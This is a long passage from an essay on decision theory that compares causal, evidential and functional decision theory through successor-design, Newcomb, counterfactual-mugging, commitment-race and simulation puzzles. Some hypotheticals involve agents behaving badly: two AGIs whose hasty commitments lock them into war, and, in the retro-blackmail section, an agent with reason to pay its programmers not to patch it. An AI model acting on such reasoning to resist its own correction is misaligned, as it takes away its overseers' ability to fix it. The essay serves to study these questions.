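A critic can object that FDT and UDT require the agent to suppose something impossible, that its own procedure had a different output, when there is no accepted theory of what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula takes the graph of logical dependence as given, and they consider how to construct it perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

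They first reply that people already reason about impossible suppositions, as when mathematicians discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture may be true and its denial may therefore be a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow kind of question, such as how a certain predictor's forecast would change, and that people can often answer such questions when they notice someone predicting them.

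This is a good reply when the predictor runs the successor's program, because on any reasonable account of logical dependence his copy gives the same answer. It is less convincing when the predictor uses a rough theory of how such programs behave. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own procedure if someone had disguised it or rewritten it in another programming language. They also describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the right graph, the opponent's act depends on both the agent's procedure and a source of chance, but no one has a general method for finding such a graph from a physical description of the world.

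The agent might avoid the impossible supposition by asking what would happen if it used a *different* procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this and find that it leads back to the same problem. The predictor modelled the agent's actual procedure, so the comparison is useful only if the agent imagines that he predicted as if that procedure had behaved like the other one. To do this, the agent must know what would follow if its actual procedure had given a different answer.

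Searching for proofs requires no graph, but it can go wrong in another way. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always chooses "Low", worth 1, although "Medium" is worth 2 and "High" is worth 3. One can prove that the program does not choose Medium. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one can also prove that if it chose Medium it would receive 3. A proof search looking for the program's best option may select Medium because the program never chooses it. This doesn't happen when the search evaluates its own choices. If it proved that it would not choose an option, and reasoning from that proof led it to choose the option, it would contradict what it had proved. But a proof search needs an idealized machine that can tell whether a proof exists, and it has trouble with chance events, where there may be no proof of any particular outcome.

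CDT also lacks a settled rule for drawing its graph, but Soares and Fallenstein think UDT's graph is considerably harder to construct. A functional parent can therefore be confident about which design to build when a predictor runs her code, but she may have no definite answer when the predictor judges her by loose resemblance to other agents.

### Where to judge policies from

Even a complete account of logical dependence would leave open which beliefs an agent should use to compare policies. Dai's example of *counterfactual mugging* shows why this matters. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have handed over the $100 after heads. The agent starts with $100. By its beliefs before the toss, the policies are worth:

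Pay after heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse after heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

Given what the agent believes after seeing heads, it ends up with $100 if it refuses and nothing if it pays. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both CDT and EDT agents refuse when asked, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A UDT agent uses its earlier beliefs and pays. But an agent has many earlier sets of beliefs, and usually had not yet learned a given fact at some of those earlier times, so someone has to decide how far back to go, as Meacham found with his "initial" beliefs.

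A comment on Dai's post suggests that the successor imagine the table its creator would have written, given enough time, to list the best output for every input, and then follow that table. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. It handles counterfactual mugging if the creator wrote the program before the toss, but the successor also inherits the creator's view of what is fixed. The suggestion arose from a case in which two people each design a program for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, with the code hidden. If the designers think it rational to defect, their programs will defect too. A successor that asks what a parent that follows CDT would have wanted at 7am is son-of-CDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats following an earlier standpoint as cooperation with one's past self, separate from the theory of rational choice. That may make the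 advice easier to accept, but the agent still has to choose which past self to cooperate with.

An agent knows less at an early standpoint than at a later one. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents who each want to commit before the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other has already done the same. This gives each agent a reason to commit early, before it has had much time to think about what to commit to. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. In his example, two artificial general intelligences commit to punishing bullies before they have thought carefully about what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and their commitments lock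 them into a war that neither wanted.

Kokotajlo stresses that "first" and "later" in such a race depend on who has learned about whose commitment before choosing, which need not match clock time. A numbers game in Soares and Fallenstein shows how a better predictor can lose for this reason. A person and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person expects the agent to predict whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. A policy of refusing anything below 5 might have discouraged her from writing 9, but it would have earned nothing against someone who would write 9 regardless.

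Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* what an agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it overlooked when choosing its policy. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly. Her payoff is 0 if the other driver swerves, −1 if she alone swerves and −10 if they crash. A policy of never swerving is best, because the predictor foresees it and swerves. Then Alice sees the other driver keep going, and only then realizes that some drivers might be crazy and won't swerve whatever she does.

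A closed-minded agent keeps to her policy and crashes if the driver is crazy. An open-minded agent works out what her earlier beliefs should have been if she had known about crazy drivers, and then follows the policy those beliefs support. If she would have put the chance of a crazy driver at more than 10%, she swerves, because the −1 from swerving is better than the expected −10 times that chance from not swerving. But a sane predictor can exploit this by keeping going, because he knows she will then think of crazy drivers and swerve. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0 from him.

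Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the policy that is best by her improved beliefs and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer that she follow that policy, because closed-mindedness can be disastrous if the original beliefs left out something important. They also note that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, for example if other agents found a fixed policy easier to predict. A parent designing an updateless successor must therefore decide which later discoveries may change its policy, and other agents may respond to her decision.

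*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) treats deciding which acts should depend on which information as the central difficulty. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that the earlier self still has to make that decision. Letting an act depend on what others do helps the agent respond well to them, but may also let them exploit the agent. Soto sees no rule for the decision that works whatever the agent believes, and thinks that updateless agents with different starting beliefs may choose policies that clash.

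Another commenter proposed a compromise in which agents update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Thinking longer would then never disadvantage an agent by its own standards, so it would have less reason to commit before thinking. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents might still gain by committing before doing the calculations. The commenter accepted that the compromise would lose some money in cases like a counterfactual mugging based on a mathematical fact instead of a coin flip.

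This makes little difference in the 6am problem, because a functional parent will build a successor that one-boxes whether she judges policies by what she knew at birth or by what she knows at 7am. Which knowledge she uses matters more in blackmail and bargaining, where a parent who favors a policy of refusal may face someone whose own commitments prevent them from backing down.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could avoid a race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and withdrew the claim that the approach made outside influence easy to resist, but still thought that part of the proposal might keep a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk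 published a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no party worse off than it would otherwise have been.

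## Whether doing badly in old dilemmas counts against causal decision theory

If one predictor looked at 6am and another looks at 8am, a causal parent's successor can expect $1,001,000 and a functional parent's $1,980,000. Both parents want money and can work out these figures, yet the causal parent thinks she built the best successor available to her. Critics of CDT take the $979,000 difference as a sign that the theory is wrong. Its defenders think she could never have prevented the loss.

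### Endorsing one's own use

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, which CDT does not. A CDT agent with the opportunity will rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future dilemmas, while still using it in Newcomb-like problems that have already begun. They are willing to praise such a theory for recognizing its own flaws, but they don't think it is a strong candidate for the true theory of rational choice. (Meacham's test of whether a theory recommends itself is a more exact version of the same idea.)

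Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, a causal reasoner has nothing to gain by paying. She knows this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. She would bind herself to pay if she could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding takes foresight and sometimes money, and the driver cares only about whether she will pay.

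Causal decision theorists reply that a disposition can be worth having even when the acts it leads to are irrational. On this view, the hitchhiker should want to be someone who pays, but she should keep her money once she reaches the city. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess accepts this kind of inconsistency over time as rational, and that the causal decision theorist James Joyce did too in a 2015 conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses.

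William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) defends Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who knows exactly what each option pays should take the one that pays most. Paying the driver after reaching the city violates it. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past* asked how an earlier commitment could lead to a violation, since someone already committed has no decision left to make. Carlsmith agreed that no decision is left if the commitment literally removes the choice, but pointed out that we usually think of keeping a promise as a choice. The principle rules out a successor that leaves the thousand after seeing the million, but not one that one-boxes on an old scan while the box is shut, because nobody then knows what each option pays.

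CDT fails to endorse itself only when the scan is still to come. A causal parent who designs a successor at 7am solely for the 6am problem will install CDT, so the theory endorses its own use in the old dilemma, even though the successor does badly there. In the 8am problem CDT doesn't endorse itself, but the successor she designs one-boxes and does well. Son-of-CDT would also give its descendants the cut-off time it inherited, so it endorses itself and still fails to get the 6am predictor's million. An argument that this loss reveals a defect must therefore rest on something other than a failure of self-endorsement.

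Yudkowsky and Soares argue that followers of all three theories would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They add that it would be strange if loving parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from their children. A parent who follows causal decision theory can agree that the news is good. If she hears at 9am that her daughter follows FDT, she can infer that the predictor who made his prediction at 6am probably foresaw this and filled his box. But if she chooses a textbook for her daughter at 7am, she will want one that teaches one-boxing when the scan happens after that and two-boxing with the 6am predictor, because her gift can't put money in his box. The argument will persuade only someone who already thinks that the good news about a design, or the prediction that goes with it, is a reason to choose that design.

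### What a wish to change oneself proves

Carlsmith is a one-boxer, but he thinks that a causal reasoner's wish to become a one-boxer before the prediction proves little, because in the right circumstances it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything. If a powerful predictor would pay millions to people who believe that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring that belief, even though it would still be false. He allows that one might repair the argument by considering only changes that help in a wide range of cases, or only problems that seem fair.

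Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does in it. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor doesn't care why someone one-boxes. But they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punisher looks only at acts, yet the FDT agent will always lose and a CDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this game as unfair to the FDT agent, and would compare her result with a CDT agent's result when the punisher has a copy of the CDT agent instead. They have no general rule for making such substitutions.

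Carlsmith's warning doesn't apply to old scans, because a causal parent wouldn't want to build a one-boxer for the 6am problem. A discussion in the comments on his post reached the same limit. One commenter imagined Alice and Bob, who fully trust CDT and decide to commit immediately to one-boxing in all problems of Newcomb's type. After a lot of mathematics, they arrive at something like FDT without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, replied that Alice and Bob would only have reached son-of-CDT. If the predictor had made his forecast before they talked, they would still two-box, even if he could foresee how the talk would end. This didn't seem sane to dxu, who concluded that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

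A third commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggested thinking of a CDT agent as one that doesn't care about events outside its future. As time passes, it stops caring about more and more events. Rewriting itself prevents further loss but doesn't restore its concern for the events it has already stopped caring about. This view correctly predicts what a causal parent will build, since someone indifferent to the contents of the 6am box would also build the split design. But it seems wrong about what she wants. She would be delighted to learn that the box was full. She just believes that no design of hers would fill it, and dxu gives no reason to think she is mistaken.

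Yudkowsky and Soares argue by comparing the predictor with a disease. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so refraining from smoking would not remove the lesion. Two-boxers say that one-boxing likewise would not fill the box. Yudkowsky answered by offering a causal reasoner two ways to bind herself. One makes her one-box and takes effect before the prediction. The other stops her smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first and refuse the second, so the two problems must differ in some way that matters to her choice.

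That answer depends on when the first binding takes effect. If it takes effect after the scan, she refuses both bindings, and her preferences no longer distinguish a predictor from a lesion. For an old scan, a functional reasoner has to argue directly that the forecast depends on the agent's procedure and that the cancer does not.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) makes the comparison in small steps. It starts with simpler problems, including a version of the smoking lesion problem in which the lesion affects people's decision rule. It then moves to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for every participant, and finally to the standard one. Anyone who disagrees with CDT at the end should be able to identify the step where the disagreement began. A functional reasoner can reply that only the last predictor has modelled this particular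 agent. Forecasts about successors may be of either kind, since a 6am predictor who leaves his box empty for every causal parent is close to the impersonal case, but one who has worked through a particular parent's reasoning is closer to the standard one.

### Better options or better choices

The objection "why ain't you rich?" applies to old scans as much as to new ones. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, dismisses it with a case in which evidential reasoners are the ones who foreseeably lose money. In the case, Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90%.

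| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she is going to win it or lose it, but not which team will win. If she is going to win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet pays $1. If she is going to lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet costs $2. An evidential reasoner therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and her average result is:

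0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

A causal reasoner considers which team will win, which neither bet can affect. He always backs the Yankees and gains an average of $0.70.

Carlsmith finds the case suspicious because Mary can combine the announcement with what she knows about her own decision. Suppose she hears that she will lose and leans towards the Red Sox. She can then infer that the Yankees will win, which is a reason to back the Yankees. But if she backs them and they win, she will have won her bet, contrary to the announcement, so her reasoning never settles. Arntzenius avoids a similar complication for the causal bettor by assuming that he has no opinion about which bet he will choose.

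Arntzenius's second example is the transparent-box case that Gibbard and Harper had used. People who take only the big prize end up richer than both causal and evidential reasoners, but he calls them insane and thinks their wealth hardly shows that they are more rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the hitchhiker faces the same problem, since the driver rescues only people who will pay her $1,000 once they are safe. Many people would pay the driver but still take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares put little trust in intuitions that change with the story. So the transparent boxes may be a good reply to the claim that EDT makes its followers rich, but not to the same claim about FDT.

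Causal reasoners can also answer that the one-boxers had better options. In Carlsmith's summary, two-boxers almost always choose between nothing and $1,000 and take the $1,000, while one-boxers almost always choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and take the smaller sum.

This reply compares agents whose boxes have the same contents, whereas the taunt lets the contents vary with the kind of agent. In his critique of FDT, MacAskill objects that "utility achieved", the measure Yudkowsky and Soares use to compare theories, is underspecified. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* proposes a more definite measure, which is how well the members of a population would do if they were all made to follow a given decision theory, perhaps through education or public policy.

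If we judge a decision theory by how well people do after being taught it, the result in Newcomb's problem seems to depend on when they are taught. Pupils who learn to one-box before the predictors examine anyone will find the boxes full, but if the lessons come as a surprise afterwards, one-boxing loses each pupil $1,000. By this measure, a successor does better to two-box if the prediction was based on a scan made before it was designed. A critic of son-of-CDT has to compare agents who were always going to follow different theories, and the causal reasoner will say that someone designing a successor at 7am can't choose between those agents.

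### Foreseeable regret

Arntzenius also has a positive argument for CDT over EDT. He names a maxim after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. A rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He turns it into a principle called *Desire Reflection*:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Des₁(X) is how desirable someone finds X now, and the right-hand side is how desirable she now expects to find it later. His argument needs only a weaker principle, which rules out a difference between the two that arises merely from learning new evidence. You should follow the advice of a friend who shares your tastes and starting beliefs but has learned more than you, and your better-informed future self is like such a friend.

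EDT violates the weaker principle. Suppose Mary faces a small Newcomb problem with $10 at stake in the opaque box, $1 in the other box and a 90% accurate predictor. She types her choice into a computer and sees what is in the boxes before anyone carries out her instruction. Beforehand, the evidential values are $9 for one-boxing and $2 for two-boxing. Whatever she then sees, two-boxing is worth $1 more than one-boxing, and she knew in advance that this would happen. (In Arntzenius's version, she no longer fully trusts her memory of what she typed.)

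A causal reasoner avoids this. If her causal hypotheses are detailed enough, new evidence about the world before the act changes only their probabilities. Her present expectation of a hypothesis's future probability should equal its present probability. So the value she expects an act to have after the evidence arrives equals its present value.

The proof doesn't cover someone who wants to become a one-boxer on Sunday, before Monday's scan, and wants to two-box on Tuesday, because it uses the same set of hypotheses at both times. Her hypotheses on Sunday each include how the predictor would respond to anything she might do to herself, while those on Tuesday include what his notes already imply. Time has passed, but she may have learned nothing that she didn't expect. Her change of mind therefore doesn't violate the weaker principle, since new evidence didn't produce it.

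The stronger principle is a bigger problem for the causal reasoner. On Sunday she values being bound to one-box at $979,000, but she knows that on Tuesday she will value it at −$1,000. To show why such reversals are worrying, Arntzenius imagines a customer who pays 10 cents today to change a future breakfast order from orange juice to coffee, knowing that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change it back. A causal reasoner who bought a removable binding device would behave like this customer, because she would later remove it. But the predictor would foresee the removal and leave the box empty, so she buys a device that she can't remove.

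She has no reason to regret buying the device. On Friday she would like to be free to take the thousand, but she doesn't wish she had gone without it, because the box would then probably be empty. Her preferences stay the same all week, and only her influence over the outcome changes. Soares and Fallenstein count this as drift, but a defender of CDT can deny that it is regret.

The proof applies to old scans, so the maxim supports CDT in exactly the dilemmas where its followers end up poorer. The causal parent uses the same hypotheses about the 6am predictor's box at 7am and at 9am, so she can't expect any news about its contents to make her wish she had built a constant one-boxer.

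Yudkowsky and Soares cite Arntzenius's *No Regrets* and a paper by Soares and Fallenstein for the claim that a CDT agent would stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in ongoing ones. *No Regrets* doesn't make this claim or discuss self-modification, so the claim has to rest on the calculations about successors.

Schwarz doubts that reversals like Mary's are irrational. In a 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*, he imagines that she can buy a lottery ticket for $1 that has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of a clerical error, people without a ticket also have one chance in 10,000 of winning. She sensibly buys a ticket. Later, having forgotten whether she bought one, she learns whether she won. Either way, she hopes she didn't spend the dollar, and she could have known all along that she would. Schwarz adds that he hadn't read Arntzenius's paper very carefully, and his case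 differs in that buying a ticket affects whether Mary wins, whereas her choice of boxes doesn't affect what is in them. One could save the principle by limiting it to evidence about things that the act can't affect, but an evidential reasoner has no obvious reason to accept a limit drawn in causal terms.

### Choosing one step at a time

The dominance argument for two-boxing relies on the principle that one shouldn't choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would have turned out better. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching principle for *sequences* of acts, which CDT violates. Schwarz sets out Ahmed's argument in a 2021 blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

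Ahmed's example is Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing what is in the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. Betting that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
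|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet on inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet on accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet on inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

At the betting stage, a causal reasoner trusts the predictor and bets on accuracy. Knowing that she will do so, she may one-box or two-box at the first stage, depending on what she thinks the predictor expected. In either column, one-boxing and betting on accuracy pays $50 less than two-boxing and betting on inaccuracy, and two-boxing and betting on accuracy pays $50 less than one-boxing and betting on inaccuracy. Either way, she follows a sequence that she knows is worse than another.

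Schwarz replies that the original idea is to make the most of one's present situation, and that an agent directly controls only her present choice. She should treat her later choices like those of another person. Two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. He prefers a version of CDT that selects the best of the stable choices, which here is to one-box and then bet on accuracy, for an expected $125.

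This is a reasonable defence of an agent who acts one step at a time. But a parent who designs a successor for both stages controls both choices. If she does this after the scan, she could leave CDT in place and expect the $125 sequence, but she can see that a successor built to two-box and bet on inaccuracy would collect $50 more whatever the predictor did. Yet if she expects to build that successor, she should think that the predictor foresaw it, and another design looks better. According to Schwarz's calculations, someone choosing the whole plan at once has no stable choice, only a state of indecision worth $75. Being able to design her successor therefore leaves the causal parent $50 worse off in expectation, and Schwarz's point about limited control no longer explains the loss.

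### Losses that better options do not explain

Arntzenius himself rejects CDT in its usual form because of a case, due to Andy Egan, in which a decision undermines itself. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Doing so is worth 10 to him if he isn't one and −100 if he is, and not pressing it is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, but would think it 90% likely if he pressed. By the causal formula, pressing is worth:

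0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

So Johnny decides to press. But once he is sure he will press, he should think it 90% likely that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing worth −89. (Arntzenius prints −80, apparently a slip.) He regrets the decision as soon as he makes it. This can't happen in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead whatever the agent believes. Arntzenius would have Johnny keep adjusting his beliefs about what he will do until they stop changing, when he thinks he is about 10% likely to press.

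Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem of this kind that began before the agent knew of it. Death fills in his appointment book by predicting people perfectly from a past observation of the world. He meets an agent in Damascus and tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost equivalent to $1,000, and he will be waiting wherever she chooses to go. She values survival at $1,000,000. For $1, she can buy a coin whose toss Death can't predict. If she lets it decide where she goes, she has an even chance of surviving.

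A causal reasoner turns the coin down. If she adjusts her beliefs as Arntzenius recommends, she becomes 50.05% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Because she treats his location as independent of her choice, she values each city at $500,500. The coin is also worth $500,500 to her, so she won't pay an extra dollar for it, although she is certain that she will die without it.

The causal reasoner can't explain this loss by saying that other agents had better options. Wherever Death has decided to go, an agent who buys the coin has an even chance of escaping him. The causal reasoner goes to the city where he is, when the other would have been safe. Two-boxers can at least say that they chose the better act given what was in the box.

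Suppose a parent designs the traveller at 7am. If Death made his observation at 6am, she leaves the coin out to save the dollar. If Death will observe the traveller at 8am, she would pay up to $499,500 to put the coin in, because a traveller without one will certainly die and can save only the $1,000 cost of the journey.

Some defenders of CDT have revised the theory to deal with unstable decisions. Schwarz assumes that an act is rational only if it remains the best given that the agent will choose it, and that when no act passes this test, the agent should remain in a stable state of indecision. This ends the oscillation between Damascus and Aleppo. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that agents who follow these versions of CDT still undervalue the coin, because they treat Death's location as independent of their own.

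Philosophers have been slower to accept functional decision theory (FDT), the proposed replacement for CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and that the editors then rejected it. He thinks that its account is wrong and, separately, that it has trouble gaining acceptance among academics. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. In one of them, another act causally dominates the best act.

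Neither the self-endorsement argument nor the fear of regret gives a causal parent a reason to change what she builds for an old scan. The coin does count against her, because she turns it down while believing that it would also be her only chance of survival. Carlsmith's main reason for rejecting CDT also counts against her. Like Soares and Fallenstein, he objects to a program that defects against its exact copy because it considers cases in which the two act differently. He points out that this argument works equally well before or after the copying, and doesn't appeal to what anyone would have wished to commit to.

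## Whether a causal reasoner can still affect a prediction already made

An agent who may have an exact copy needs to settle which of the two she is before she chooses. The causal parent has so far assumed that she is the original, acting at 7am, an hour too late to influence the 6am predictor. But suppose the predictor makes his forecast by running a detailed simulation of her. The simulated parent also believes that it is 7am and that the scan is over, but her decision determines the forecast.

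This is possible because a scan gives the predictor only measurements, and he still has to work out from them what she will do. If he looks up the answer in a chart, nothing she does after the scan can affect it. If he runs a replica of her, the replica will reason as she does and make a choice after the scan, and that choice will determine what goes in the box. A causal reasoner who might be the replica may therefore have a reason to one-box on an old scan without giving up CDT.

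### The chance of being the simulation

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gave an early version of this argument. He thought that the only plausible way to predict people accurately was to simulate them from brain measurements far beyond present technology. If consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious, and nobody deliberating in front of the boxes could rule out being the simulation. Appealing to a friend who has seen inside the box then doesn't help, because the person deliberating may be in a simulation that doesn't include the friend.

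Neal's later paper, *When to take one box, when to take two*, works out the causal sum. If she is the real participant, one-boxing costs her $1,000 whatever the box contains. If she is the simulated one, it makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real box, and the real participant gains that much whether she then takes one box or two. Write σ for her probability of being the simulated participant. The advantage of one-boxing is:

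σ × $1,000,000 − (1 − σ) × $1,000

This is positive when σ is above 1 in 1,001. Neal puts σ at one half, since there is one participant of each kind and the participant has no evidence about which she is. One-boxing is then $499,500 better. With a perfect predictor the evidential advantage is $999,000, twice as much, because, Neal explains, two of her face the choice and a causal reasoner counts the effect of only one of them at a time.

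The sum assumes that the simulated participant cares about money she will never spend, since the predictor will presumably switch her off once she has chosen. If she cared only about her own fate, her choice would matter to her only if she were real, so CDT would recommend choosing as if she were, which means two-boxing. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's and who is never sure that she isn't the real participant. He doubts that it is even coherent, because people change from minute to minute and still act for the sake of their later selves. This explains why she might care, but perhaps doesn't prove that she must. Even if she values the real participant's money at only a tenth of her own, though, the threshold rises only to 1 in 101.

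A more serious doubt is whether anyone could run the simulation. Neal points out that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and he expects even a very good simulation to sometimes choose differently from the original. If the participant is a program on an ordinary digital computer, copying is easy, and the predictor could be right every time by running a duplicate in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine. Neal doesn't assume that such a program should choose as a person should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

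### How much doubt blackmail requires

In retro blackmail, the researcher's model of the agent takes the place of the simulated participant. The virus costs an unpatched agent $100 million, because it pays, and a patched agent $150 million, because it refuses. If the agent might itself be the model, the patch has these effects:

| | Other instance unpatched | Other instance patched |
|---|---|---|
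| Agent is the model | Saves $100 million | Saves $150 million |
| Agent is real | Costs $50 million | No effect |

Suppose the agent expects its other instance to stay unpatched. The patch then has a causal advantage of σ × $100 million − (1 − σ) × $50 million, which is positive when σ is above one-third. More generally, if c is the probability that the other instance avoids the patch, the advantage is:

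σ × $150 million − c × $50 million

The agent should therefore take the patch whenever σ is above c/3. If it thinks it is equally likely to be either instance, the patch is worth at least $25 million, and the agent no longer has reason to pay its programmers not to patch it.

An agent must assign a probability of more than one-third to being the model before it will accept the patch, compared with 1 in 1,001 for one-boxing. The threshold is much higher because, by accepting the patch, the agent loses half as much if it is real as it saves if it is the model.

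### From simulations to a general method

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, asked whether causal reasoners can always escape in this way. In the title, "anthropics" means reasoning about who or where one is, and the *ex ante* optimal policy is the one that looks best before the problem begins. They score each policy evidentially, by the average payoff that goes with following it.

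In their model, a *dependant* is anything that responds to the agent's policy, such as the predictor. A *dependence function* F gives the dependant's behavior for each possible policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, an exact copy of the agent has F(p) = p, and a 99% accurate predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 0.01 + 0.98p.

The agent also needs a rule for her probability of being at each point where someone makes a choice. Cooper and colleagues start from a rule called Generalised Thirding:

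P(s | π) = E[#(s) | π] / Σ E[#(s′) | π]

Here π is her policy, #(s) is the number of times decision point s occurs, and the sum is over all decision points. Her credence that she is at a given point is the expected number of times that point occurs, divided by the expected total for all points.

In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of one-third, and "halfers" say one-half. Cooper and colleagues build the same structure into Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. He tosses a coin, fills the box at random if it lands heads, and simulates the agent if it lands tails. A thirder gives herself a one-third chance of being the simulation, and a halfer gives herself one-quarter. Both should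 one-box, because the expected causal advantage of doing so is about $332,667 for the thirder and $249,250 for the halfer.

The choice between the thirder and halfer rules can matter more in blackmail. Suppose the researcher tosses the same coin, releases the virus at random on heads, and follows a simulation on tails. If the agent expects its other instance to be unpatched, the patch is worth about $8.3 million to a thirder and exactly nothing to a halfer. If the researcher were slightly less accurate, the halfer would refuse the patch.

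Cooper and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* for a causal reasoner with these beliefs if every act it might produce is causally best, assuming that she follows the policy everywhere else. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that if every dependant is an exact copy, the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable for a thirder. The 2024 paper extends this result to imperfect dependants in several steps.

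The simplest extension covers a dependant whose behavior can be reproduced by running a fixed number of independent simulations and applying some rule to their choices. This is possible when F is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If F is only continuous, simulations can approximate it arbitrarily closely, and the best policies for the approximations approach those for the original problem. If F is differentiable, a simulation model can match it for small changes around the policy the agent expects to follow, which is enough to make the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable.

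Their most general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, needs no simulations. It treats the agent as possibly being the dependant, with a weight for how much credence this gets and a function for how her act would change the dependant's behavior. For the 99% predictor, one allowed choice gives her an even chance of "being" the prediction, where one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 1% to 99%. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then:

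0.5 × $980,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $489,500

Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is certain to act exactly as the agent does, she should perhaps treat it as a copy, however it works internally. But the method allows infinitely many weights. She could put her chance of being the prediction at nine-tenths instead of one half, and one-boxing would still be the better choice if she gave each act a correspondingly smaller effect. It is hard to regard a probability she can set so freely as a belief about whether she is the prediction. The method shows that causal reasoning is compatible with one-boxing, but a causal reasoner who doesn't already want that result has little reason to adopt the beliefs it requires.

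### Bad policies that also pass

The theorems show that the best policy is ratifiable, but other policies can be too. In these models, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the slope of its ex ante value towards each act is zero or negative. Even the worst policy can be ratifiable, because the slope is zero at the bottom of a curve as well as at the top.

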